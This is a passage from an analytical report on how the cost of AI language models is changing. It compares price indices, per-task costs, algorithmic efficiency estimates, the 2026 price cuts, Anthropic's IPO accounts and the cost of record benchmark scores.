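Models from different years differ in other ways too, so the flags do not prove that test questions leaked. The scale without the six benchmarks may also still be affected by leaked questions. Zhu's main pre-registered test, which compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, could run on only three anchors. The appendix flags all three, and none is among the six. Only one anchor, the mathematics test MATH Level 5, has no flag from either test. The lower rates of 0.34 to 0.38 are therefore better read as evidence that the measurement is fragile than as a corrected answer.

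### The price per task remains unknown

Zhu also built indices of the price per completed task, multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The August version said this price had "stopped falling". The November revision withdrew that result and said only that the data do not establish a decline.

The data do not establish a rise or a standstill either. Over three slightly different periods, the pre-registered treatment gives a rise of 0.31 a year in logs, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48. All three intervals include zero, and the last extends to a fall of 1.45, which is more than fourfold a year.

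The weakness is in the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured once, in July or August 2026. Zhu applied them to every earlier month, so the series cannot show any change in a model's token use over time. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to test the 13x figure.

### The OECD index and a simpler alternative

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by an average of 80% in two years, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025). Zhu gives the exact period as March 2023 to January 2025, which makes the log rate about 0.88 a year. That index covers image and audio models as well as text models. A text-only version, published in the OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That is a log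 rate of about 0.7 a year, which means prices roughly halved each year.

The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on the underlying database, defines a model's price as the average across all the providers that offer it, while threshold studies usually take the cheapest provider. This difference matters when comparing rates, as does the OECD's adjustment of the output price of reasoning models for the hidden tokens that users are charged for. The adjustment moves the index part of the way from price per token towards price per task. The published formula multiplies the output price by the share of output tokens that appear in the final answer. As written, this would make reasoning models look cheaper, so the intended multiplier is presumably the inverse of that share.

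In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) divide each leading model's token price by its score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They avoid hedonic regression because, they argue, it needs a stable set of measurable characteristics, and AI often improves through sudden changes in design or scale. They find that the adjusted price fell 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, compared with 24.5% a year for unadjusted token prices.

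The first figure is very close to Zhu's 40% but supports it only weakly. The trend is based on 19 model releases, after excluding DeepSeek R1 and one very expensive model and giving six others less weight. The division also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the Capabilities Index, a problem that the regression avoids. Bontadini and colleagues describe GPT-4 as scoring around 120 on the index and the leading models of March 2026 as scoring around 160. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same improvement would count as a tripling of capability instead of a gain of one third.

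Their results are also hard to reproduce from the method they describe. The price per million tokens fell from $45 to $21, and the draft gives about $8 after adjusting for capability. But if capability rose from a score of 120 to 160, dividing price by score would lower the $21 only to about $16.

### From 0.51 to 2.6

Emberson and Roodman's log rate of about 2.6 is five times Zhu's main estimate. In annual factors, the gap is between 13x and 1.7x.

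| Measure | Period | Log rate per year | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models (Zhu) | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.07 | 1.07x |
| Cheapest model above median capability (Zhu) | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.46 | 1.6x |
| Hedonic index (Zhu) | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.51 | 1.7x |
| OECD index, text models | Jan 2024 – Apr 2026 | 0.7 | 2.0x |
| Cheapest model above 75th percentile (Zhu) | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.84 | 2.3x |
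| OECD index, all types of model | Mar 2023 – Jan 2025 | 0.88 | 2.4x |
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Emberson and Roodman) | from 2023 | 2.6 | 13x |

One likely reason for the gap is that a hedonic index averages over everything on sale, including old models that are no longer good value. In the invented market, the average quality-adjusted price falls by 51% while C's falls by 75%. In the real market, old models accumulate quickly. André and colleagues found that cheaper and better models replaced 30% of those on the price-performance frontier every month.

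Tracking only the cheapest model above a fixed capability in Zhu's panel shows how much this matters. For the median capability of models on sale in January 2025, the lowest token price fell at a log rate of 0.46 a year, slightly more slowly than the hedonic index. For the 75th percentile the rate was 0.84, though it ranges from 0.22 to 1.45 across plausible values of θ. Choosing the cheapest model therefore closes little of the gap at these capability levels.

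Part of the remaining difference comes from the thresholds, since costs fall fastest for newly reached scores. By July 2026, more than 250 models in the panel exceeded each threshold, so neither was still close to the capability ceiling. But even for scores first reached two years earlier, Emberson and Roodman's log rate was about 1.5, well above 0.84.

Counting tokens instead of tasks could explain much of the remaining gap, because a token price leaves out any saving from a model that needs fewer tokens for the same score. Emberson and Roodman count such savings. Gundlach and colleagues also count them, though without simulated budgets, and their rate for GPQA Diamond lies in between, at about 1.7 in logs. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same models and months, so the size of this effect is a guess.

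The difference in periods probably explains less of the gap. Extending Zhu's series back to February 2024 with a single regression gives a slower decline of 0.26 a year. The cost of a fixed score on FrontierMath also dropped sharply in mid-2026, when Zhu's index was flat.

The selection of models may matter more. Zhu's main index weights every model equally, regardless of use. For 56 models, Zhu also had 2025 usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many providers. The hedonic index for these models fell at a log rate of 1.94 a year (about 7x) when they were weighted equally, and 3.07 (about 22x) when they were weighted by the number of tokens customers used. Emberson and Roodman's 13x lies between the two. The matched-model index for the same 56 models rose.

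Most of the increase from 0.51 appears before any weighting, so it comes from the choice of models, a simpler regression and a period that leaves out the flat months of 2026. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most companies can. Still, the result suggests that prices have fallen much faster for the models people choose on an open marketplace than for the average model on sale.

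### Which rate for which purpose

The choice of index greatly affects national accounts, where statisticians estimate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If spending on AI doubles in a year, estimated real output grows 2.2-fold with a price fall of 7%, 3.3-fold with a fall of 40%, and 26-fold with a 13-fold fall.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) also estimates growth on the largest of these scales. It finds that quality-adjusted "AI GDP" grew by more than 2,500%, or at least 26-fold, in each of 2024 and 2025. This estimate starts from the growth of data centres, chip efficiency and algorithms instead of from prices.

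The best index for deflating spending would be a hedonic one weighted by what customers buy, but nobody has one for the whole market. The lowest price for each benchmark score is a poor substitute, because it treats all customers as if they switched to the best offer immediately. Zhu recommends publishing any official index with the range of results from different methods, and measuring token use every month so that a price per task can be calculated.

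A company deciding when to automate a particular job needs the fixed-capability cost instead, ideally measured on its own tasks. The hedonic index could overstate or understate its savings. In the invented market, the index halves while a buyer who needs only A's level saves 4%, but on real benchmarks the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen much faster than the index. A company with software tied to one model should budget using a rate close to the matched-model rate until it is ready to switch.

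A customer's total bill also depends on how much AI the customer uses, so none of these rates predicts it. The OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task, so the effective cost of using AI may rise even while quality-adjusted token prices fall.

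## What makes a given capability cheaper to run and to train?

The price of an answer depends on how many tokens the model processes, how much computation each token takes, what the computation costs and how much the provider charges on top. As a rough formula,

price per answer = T × O × (h / u) × m.

T is the number of tokens, and O is the number of arithmetic operations per token. One operation costs h on a chip running at full capacity, and u is the share of that capacity the provider uses. The markup m is the price divided by the cost of serving.

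Because these terms multiply, moderate gains in each produce a large fall in price. Suppose that over one year chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar, a new model uses half the operations per token and 20% fewer tokens, the provider raises its chip utilization by 25%, and its markup falls from 2 times cost to 1.6 times. An answer of the same quality then costs about a fifth as much (1.3 × 2 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 5.1).

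### Cheaper tokens and fewer of them

Hardware improves much more slowly than AI prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI data that hardware improves by about 30% a year, so most of a 5x or 10x annual fall in price must come from something else.

Much of the reduction in cost comes from using smaller models. The number of operations per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for that token, called its active parameters. The chip also has to fetch these parameters from memory, so using fewer reduces both arithmetic and memory traffic. In an earlier post on inference efficiency, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call active parameters the most important factor in the cost of serving a model.

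Developers can get similar quality from fewer active parameters through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. They can also overtrain a small model, which means training it on far more text than would be economical if training were the only cost. Overtraining makes the training run more expensive but every later use cheaper.

A mixture-of-experts model reduces active parameters by splitting much of its network into parts called experts and using a small routing component to pick a few of them for each token. Such a model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token does about a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional "dense" model of the same size, although the chips still have to hold all 30 billion in memory.

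Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models tested on GPQA Diamond, mixture-of-experts models occupied much of the price-performance frontier at moderate and high costs. Dense models were the cheapest at low scores but levelled off at about 60% correct. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so it is unclear how much of their advantage comes from their design.

Better serving software makes it cheaper to run the same model on the same chips. According to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, this matters most for output, because a model reads a prompt in one parallel pass but writes one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory again for each one. Output tokens therefore cost five or six times as much as input tokens on the price lists PitchBook examined.

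Providers use batching to handle many customers' requests together, so each fetch of the model's parameters from memory serves all of them, though large batches slow down each reply. With caching, the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one by one. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the chip has less data to move.

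A model can also become cheaper by needing fewer tokens for the same work. Lazarevič, in *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Its input and output prices were 20% below those of Opus 5, but Anthropic said a typical task cost about 40% less. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, the number of tokens fell by at most 25%, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and probably by less, because the price of cached input fell by 60%.

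### How much of the fall is technical?

Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these causes using prices alone. They rely on open-weight models, which anyone with suitable chips can download and sell access to. A host that charges much more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one, so the price of an open-weight model should stay close to the cost of serving it. The price of a proprietary model can also fall because its developer accepts a smaller profit.

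They therefore reran their regression on open-weight models alone. Among those on the frontier, the cost of a given score fell 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on the mock AIME. After dividing out the hardware gain, they attribute the remaining 3.2x and 3.3x to algorithmic efficiency. By this they mean all technical progress apart from hardware, including distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better training data.

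They attribute the faster fall in proprietary prices to competition. Each competition factor below is the estimate for all frontier models divided by the estimate for open-weight ones.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Competition | 1.15x | 2.5x |
| Total annual fall in cost | 5.3x | 11.7x |

In log terms, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about 70% of the fall on science questions and just under half on mathematics.

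The two algorithmic estimates nearly agree, but both are imprecise. Their 90% intervals run from 1.5x to 6.8x and from 1.4x to 7.9x, and these leave out any uncertainty in the hardware gain. Competition could easily have had no effect on GPQA Diamond, because the interval for all models (2.4x to 11.5x) is almost the same as the interval for open-weight models (2.2x to 9.6x).

The hardware correction is also slightly inconsistent with its source. Dividing by 1.43 is right if the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, but according to the title of the Epoch AI source, performance per dollar improves by 30%, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic estimates to about 3.5x and 3.6x.

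Which models are included matters far more. Among all open-weight models, including those off the frontier, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year (interval 0.6x to 2.4x), less than the gain from hardware alone. The 3x figure therefore describes the most cost-efficient open-weight models, not the typical one.

### Do open-weight prices equal cost?

The method works even if hosts make a profit, as long as the ratio of price to cost stays the same. If, for example, serving costs made up 50% of the typical host's price at the start of the 19-month study and 80% at the end, prices would have fallen about 1.35x a year faster than costs, and the algorithmic estimate for GPQA Diamond would drop from 3.2x to 2.4x.

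Some hosts also charge more for faster replies. In the discussion under the earlier post, the research team agreed that many hosts' prices reflect speed, and said they hoped that using the cheapest host for each model would limit the problem. The prices of some old models rose when cheap hosts stopped offering them. Gundlach and colleagues left these increases out, and the omission could make the measured price decline slightly faster.

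Another difficulty is that the competition factor includes any technical advantage that proprietary developers have. If OpenAI or Google learned to distil mathematical ability into small models faster than open-weight developers did, the method would count the saving as a lower profit margin.

The earlier post compares the current prices of old and new open-weight models, which all run on current chips, so it needs no hardware correction. Regression showed output and blended prices falling 3x to 4x a year, while the prices of the cheapest models at each quality level fell about 12x a year. These figures are for token prices, not costs per task.

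Gundlach and colleagues also cite an experimental study of energy efficiency by Saad-Falcon and colleagues as finding a gain similar to their 3x. With hardware held constant, the study found a 3.1x gain over the two years from 2023 to 2025. That is about 1.8x a year, close to the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' intervals.

### The price cuts of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers began to cut the prices of proprietary models already on sale, which they had rarely done before. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes, in dollars per million tokens:

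| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna, launch | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, price cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, launch | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, launch | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, price cut | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, launch | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
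| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, launch | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, launch | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, launch | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| June | Claude Fable 5, launch | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, launch | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 |

The price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna is the most informative because it was 80% and came less than five weeks after launch. Chips do not become five times cheaper in that time, and a fivefold gain from serving software alone would be extraordinary, so most of the cut probably came out of OpenAI's margin. Woolf points out that, at its old price, Luna would have done worse than the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

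The same cut probably accounts for part of the 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond, since it came one day before those 18 months ended. At the launch price, the fall would have been about 145-fold, or 28x a year instead of 80x.

Competition was strong throughout this period. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that companies increasingly used cheap open-weight models from China for some tasks. Among about 120,000 companies that use OpenAI and Anthropic through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of spending on the two providers fell from three quarters at the start of the year to roughly half in September.

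It can be hard to tell how much a cut to one small entry on a price list lowers the total cost. Woolf estimates that the 75% cut in Fable's cached-input price made the model 70–75% cheaper for coding agents, because nearly all of their tokens are cached input. Anthropic puts the saving on typical workloads at about 25%. This gap is expected if Woolf measured cached input as a share of tokens rather than of spending. With 97% cached input and 3% output, a million tokens cost $2.47 on Fable 5 and $1.74 on Fable 5.1, which is 29% less.

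The top models in some product lines became more expensive. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both launched at $10 for input and $50 for output, twice the prices of Opus 5. Anthropic had planned to raise the introductory price of Claude Sonnet 5, but made it permanent in August. By November, Anthropic had also lowered its top-tier prices with Claude Fable 5.2, which launched at $8 and $40, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*.

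### Do investors subsidise the price?

A common objection to all these figures is that AI companies use investors' money to sell below cost and win customers. Lazarevič describes a version of this from Michal Bláha, founder of the Czech organisation Hlídač státu, who expects that prices could rise considerably once companies have divided up the market and want to recover the hundreds of billions they have spent on chips and data centres.

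Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing provides the best evidence so far. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* summarises the accounts for the first half of each year:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |
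| Also after partner fees and marketing | 2% | 66% |

Anthropic's average markup (m in the formula at the start of this section) rose from 1.1 to 6.8 over that year because serving costs fell much faster than revenue per unit of work. A shrinking margin therefore cannot explain any fall in its prices. Scarcity may have contributed to the rise, along with efficiency, since Anthropic had more demand than computing capacity, which keeps chips busy and leaves little reason to discount.

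These accounts end in June, before the price cuts. Anthropic says it made the September cuts "while preserving our margins", but has not published the margin on any single model. If the average price was 6.8 times the cost of serving, even an 80% cut would leave it about a third above that cost. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether Luna sells at a profit.

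Outside estimates are a poor substitute for a company's accounts. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. Analysts can define gross margin in different ways, but this estimate would be hard to reconcile with either the 85% or the 66%.

A company can cover its serving costs and still depend on investors to pay for training. By mid-2026, Anthropic's customers were paying for nearly all of its costs, including research. The company spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating loss of $693 million for that period, with the company's first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, coming in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that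 the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

Bláha's objection applies more strongly to the years ahead. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year after delivery, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. But if demand is lower than expected, prices might fall further before they rise, because a company with idle chips gains from any sale priced above its running costs.

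Part of the apparent efficiency could also be a subsidy that does not appear in the accounts. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If they charged less than the computing cost them, Anthropic's serving costs would understate the full cost of running its models.

Profit margins for individual models would help considerably to separate subsidy from efficiency. If the price halves while the percentage margin stays the same, the cost of serving has also halved, which indicates greater efficiency provided suppliers have not changed their terms. Physical measurements, such as tokens produced per chip per hour or energy used per correct answer, would not depend on those terms. Independent hosts of open-weight models offer another check, especially those without large investors. Subsidies should also become easier to identify over time, because prices that depend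 on outside money should rise when it runs out.

### The cost of training to a fixed capability

For training, researchers usually measure how much computation is needed to reach a given capability. The factor by which the dollar cost falls is the reduction in computation multiplied by the improvement in computation per dollar. If each year the computation needed falls 6x and computation per dollar improves by 30%, the cost of the training run falls 7.8x a year.

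The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the rate as roughly 2x to 6x a year. The estimate uses data only up to 2023, before reasoning models, and covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training for models of that period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced a newer estimate. They placed 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and related each model's capability C to its training computation F:

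C = k · ln(F) + b

The coefficient k measures how much capability rises with more computation, and b measures the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation.

Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same methods. They had enough data for only three families, with four models in each: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

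The result is very sensitive to k. The first two families give rates of 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs and had no strong reason to exclude it. Tracking the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9x.

The usual annual rates of algorithmic progress assume that better methods save the same proportion of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this. It attributes 88% of its estimated log gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a new balance between model size and the amount of training text. A developer with a small, fixed budget would have gained much less than the usual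 rates suggest.

### Catching up

*The Closing Window* (2026) puts published estimates at 3x to 60x a year. The high end comes from measuring catch-up, which is how quickly the computation needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated this rate from models released between 2023 and 2025. The method works like the threshold method for prices, but uses training computation instead of cost. The median rate across capability levels was about 16x a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60x. Rates for individual levels varied greatly. The researcher's overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

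Catching up is cheaper than getting there first, partly because the first developer has to discover which methods work. Later developers know the goal is reachable and often know roughly how to reach it. The first model to reach a level may also have used far more computation than necessary, because its developer cared more about setting a record than about cost.

Later developers can also use the first model's output as training data. Suppose it took 100 units of computation to train a large model and 5 more to distil its abilities into a small one. The second run used one-twentieth as much computation as the first, but a developer starting from nothing would need all 105 units. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled because a model's own training run does not include the computation that went into its teacher. Their 6x and the 16x to 60x therefore measure different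 things, and both could be right.

### Why the training and inference rates do not multiply

It may be tempting to combine a 6x fall in training cost with a 3x fall in inference cost to get an 18x gain in efficiency. But the two costs add up. If training costs D dollars, customers use the model n times and each use costs I dollars to serve, the average cost per use is

D / n + I.

Suppose the average cost per use is $2, with $1 for training and $1 for inference. If training becomes 6 times cheaper and inference 3 times cheaper, the average cost falls fourfold, to $0.17 + $0.33 = $0.50. Whatever the number of uses, the average cost falls by a factor between 3 and 6.

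The two rates also depend on each other, because developers can lower one cost by raising the other. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the amount of training text, while inference computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters. A developer who halves that number and trains on four times as much text doubles the cost of training and halves the cost of each token. If the model is just as capable as before, inference has become twice as efficient and training half as efficient, without any new discovery.

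Reasoning models make the opposite trade-off, scoring higher with the same pre-training by writing longer answers. The catch-up estimate used reasoning models' scores at their highest level of effort but did not count the extra inference. Higher inference costs for users therefore offset some of the apparent saving in training.

Which rate matters depends on the question. A company that wants to build its own model needs the training rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips, which requires the inference rate. Cheaper training does not by itself let those chips run more copies of a model. Tadepalli finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

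## Is the best available AI becoming more expensive to use?

More efficient methods lower the cost of matching an existing model's performance, but the best model can still become more expensive to use.

### Tracking the ceiling

Epoch AI tracks how capable the best models are with its Capabilities Index. It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes measurements of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

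The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate on 5 November. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that is nearly three doublings a year. For models without long reasoning, Epoch AI puts the trend at only 6 points a year. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because developers also moved their effort to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, set the last record among models without long reasoning.

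The index is based only on benchmark scores, not cost. A model that costs five dollars per question therefore gets the same value as one that costs half a cent if they answer equally well. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex set a record of 156.22 in February 2026, and by July OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156.21. Luna did not raise the record, which had already reached 162, but a few weeks later OpenAI was selling Luna for $0.20 per million input tokens.

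Some of the records also came from spending more on each answer. Of the 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, five belong to OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computation per answer than the standard versions. They scored between 0.3 and 3 points higher than those versions, and 3 points is about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. Excluding the Pro models hardly changes the long-run trend, since the record still rises 26 points from o1-mini at the start to Claude Fable 5 at the end. But all the record-setting models are reasoning models, so the index cannot show how much of that rise came from longer answers, which customers pay for.

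### Buying a higher score with longer reasoning

Longer reasoning raises a model's score because the model can try several approaches, check its steps and start again after a mistake, but the returns diminish steeply.

OpenAI's chart from the launch of o1 shows scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising from around 20% to around 80% with about 100 times more inference, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The chart's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in computation adds about 30 points. If an answer at the 20% level costs $1, the first 30 points cost another $9 and the next 30 cost another $90.

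Customers can now choose how much to spend for better performance. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and Artificial Analysis (2026) tested each on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests that includes long tasks for agents. Output rose elevenfold from the lowest setting to the highest, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, while the score rose from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76.

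The price of inference can fall while the cost of a record score rises. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of inference becoming 10 times cheaper while a slightly better score requires 100 times as much of it. If last year's record cost $1 per question, the same score would now cost 10 cents, and the new record would cost $10.

OpenAI's o3 was an early and extreme case in December 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task for its high-compute run on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles whose rules the solver must infer from a few examples. OpenAI had not yet released the model, and the run showed what it could do with a very large budget.

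In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, at $0.96 per task, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. That is roughly 3,000 times cheaper per task than the first demonstration 14 months earlier. Because the puzzles are different, the two figures do not measure how fast the cost of a fixed score fell. But they do show that the cost of a first demonstration is a poor guide to what customers will pay a year or so later.

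### The cost of running the record-holder

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running benchmarks with the best-scoring model at each date. On GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified, this cost rose 3x to 18x a year. They attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning.

The range is wide partly because the data contain few record-setting models, with seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. The period also includes the switch to reasoning models, which multiplied the number of tokens used. A developer can make that switch only once, so part of the 3x to 18x could be a one-time jump, which would make the range a poor guide to later years.

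Across all the models in the dataset, not just the best ones, the cost of a test run rose on GPQA Diamond and stayed roughly level on SWE-bench Verified, where some runs cost thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues worry that academic groups can no longer afford to check developers' claims. They also expect access to the best models, which many consumers can still use today, to become more unequal if the cost of running them keeps rising.

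### Progress at constant cost

If the best scores come from more expensive runs, progress should look slower once cost is held constant. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with two regressions. The first is a plain time trend:

logit(score) = α + β · t + error

The second adds the cost of running the benchmark:

logit(score) = α + β · t + γ · ln(cost) + error

If β is smaller in the second regression, part of the apparent progress over time coincided with higher spending. The table shows β for models on the price-performance frontier and for models that set a record.

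| Benchmark | Group | Data points | β without cost | β with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Price-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setters | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AIME | Price-performance frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| AIME | Record-setters | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Price-performance frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setters | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

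For models on the GPQA Diamond frontier, the yearly gain roughly halves, from 1.30 to 0.68 logits. Starting from a score of 50%, the larger gain leads to 79% after a year and the smaller one to 66%. The reduction is much smaller on AIME (15%) and SWE-bench Verified (19%), although the SWE-bench figure is based on 13 data points and means little.

Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, however, controlling for cost changes nothing. This does not prove that spending was unimportant. Record scores rise over time by definition, and the date alone explains 97% of their variation, which leaves almost nothing for cost to explain. The AIME results confirm that the groups are too small for this test, since the regression on five record-setters implausibly implies that spending more lowers the score.

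The claim that progress halves at constant cost therefore applies to the price-performance frontier, which includes both cheap and expensive models. The constant-cost rate of 0.68 is about two thirds of the record-setters' rate of 1.00. Gundlach and colleagues describe the same gap by saying that the record on GPQA Diamond rose 48% faster than cost-adjusted scores. The corresponding gaps are 14% on AIME and 12% on SWE-bench Verified.

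Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score available under a series of spending limits, a method that requires no regression. On GPQA Diamond, progress under the limits had levelled off by November 2025. On AIME, the limits mattered little, and a run costing 10 cents could match the score of a $1 run from about three months earlier. They suggest that scores on AIME and SWE-bench Verified gained more from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They think this raises scores without directly making each answer more expensive.

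The levelling-off on GPQA Diamond may not have lasted. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 81% at $0.0004 per question, or about 8 cents for all 198 questions.

### Costs per task in 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes the most regular figures on what leading models cost to use. In June 2026 it introduced a cost per task, which it calculated by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index by the number of tasks, including those the model failed (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

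| Date | Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5, max | 62 | $3.14 |
| 1 September | Claude Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.34 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.76 |
| Early November | Claude Fable 5.1, low | 38 | $4.47 |
| Early November | Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 50 | $10.85 |
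| Early November | GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |

The November figures come from three Artificial Analysis pages. *Claude Fable 5.1* gives those for Fable 5.1, which use version 5.0 of the index. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives those for Astra, and *GPT-6 Astra* lists the index version as 5.0.1. Scores and costs from September are not comparable with those from November, because the index now contains different and harder tasks. From September to November, Fable 5.1's cost per task rose from $2.72 to $10.85 and its score fell from 65 to 50, at the same effort setting and list prices for input and output.

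In the September rows, the answer depends on the effort setting. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote 1.7 times as many output tokens, which outweighed a saving of about $1.40 per task from cheaper cached input. One setting lower, it scored three points more than Fable 5 and cost 13% less. Tracking the cost of the highest available capability means using the maximum setting, which shows an increase, but most customers would probably be happy with the cheaper setting.

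GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list prices for input and output, but Astra cost 58% as much per task in November because it used about half as many output tokens (54 million compared with 110 million). Astra also scored seven points higher.

The best score also became cheaper at other times in 2026. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on the index in February with a run that cost less than Claude Opus 4.6's $2,486. In July, Opus 5 narrowly beat Fable 5 and cost a quarter less per task. Fable 5.1 then raised the cost of the top score by 60%, but eight days later Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Astra had matched its score at about 40% of the cost. Forty percent of the $3.76 in the table is about $1.50, roughly half of what Fable 5 cost when it led in June.

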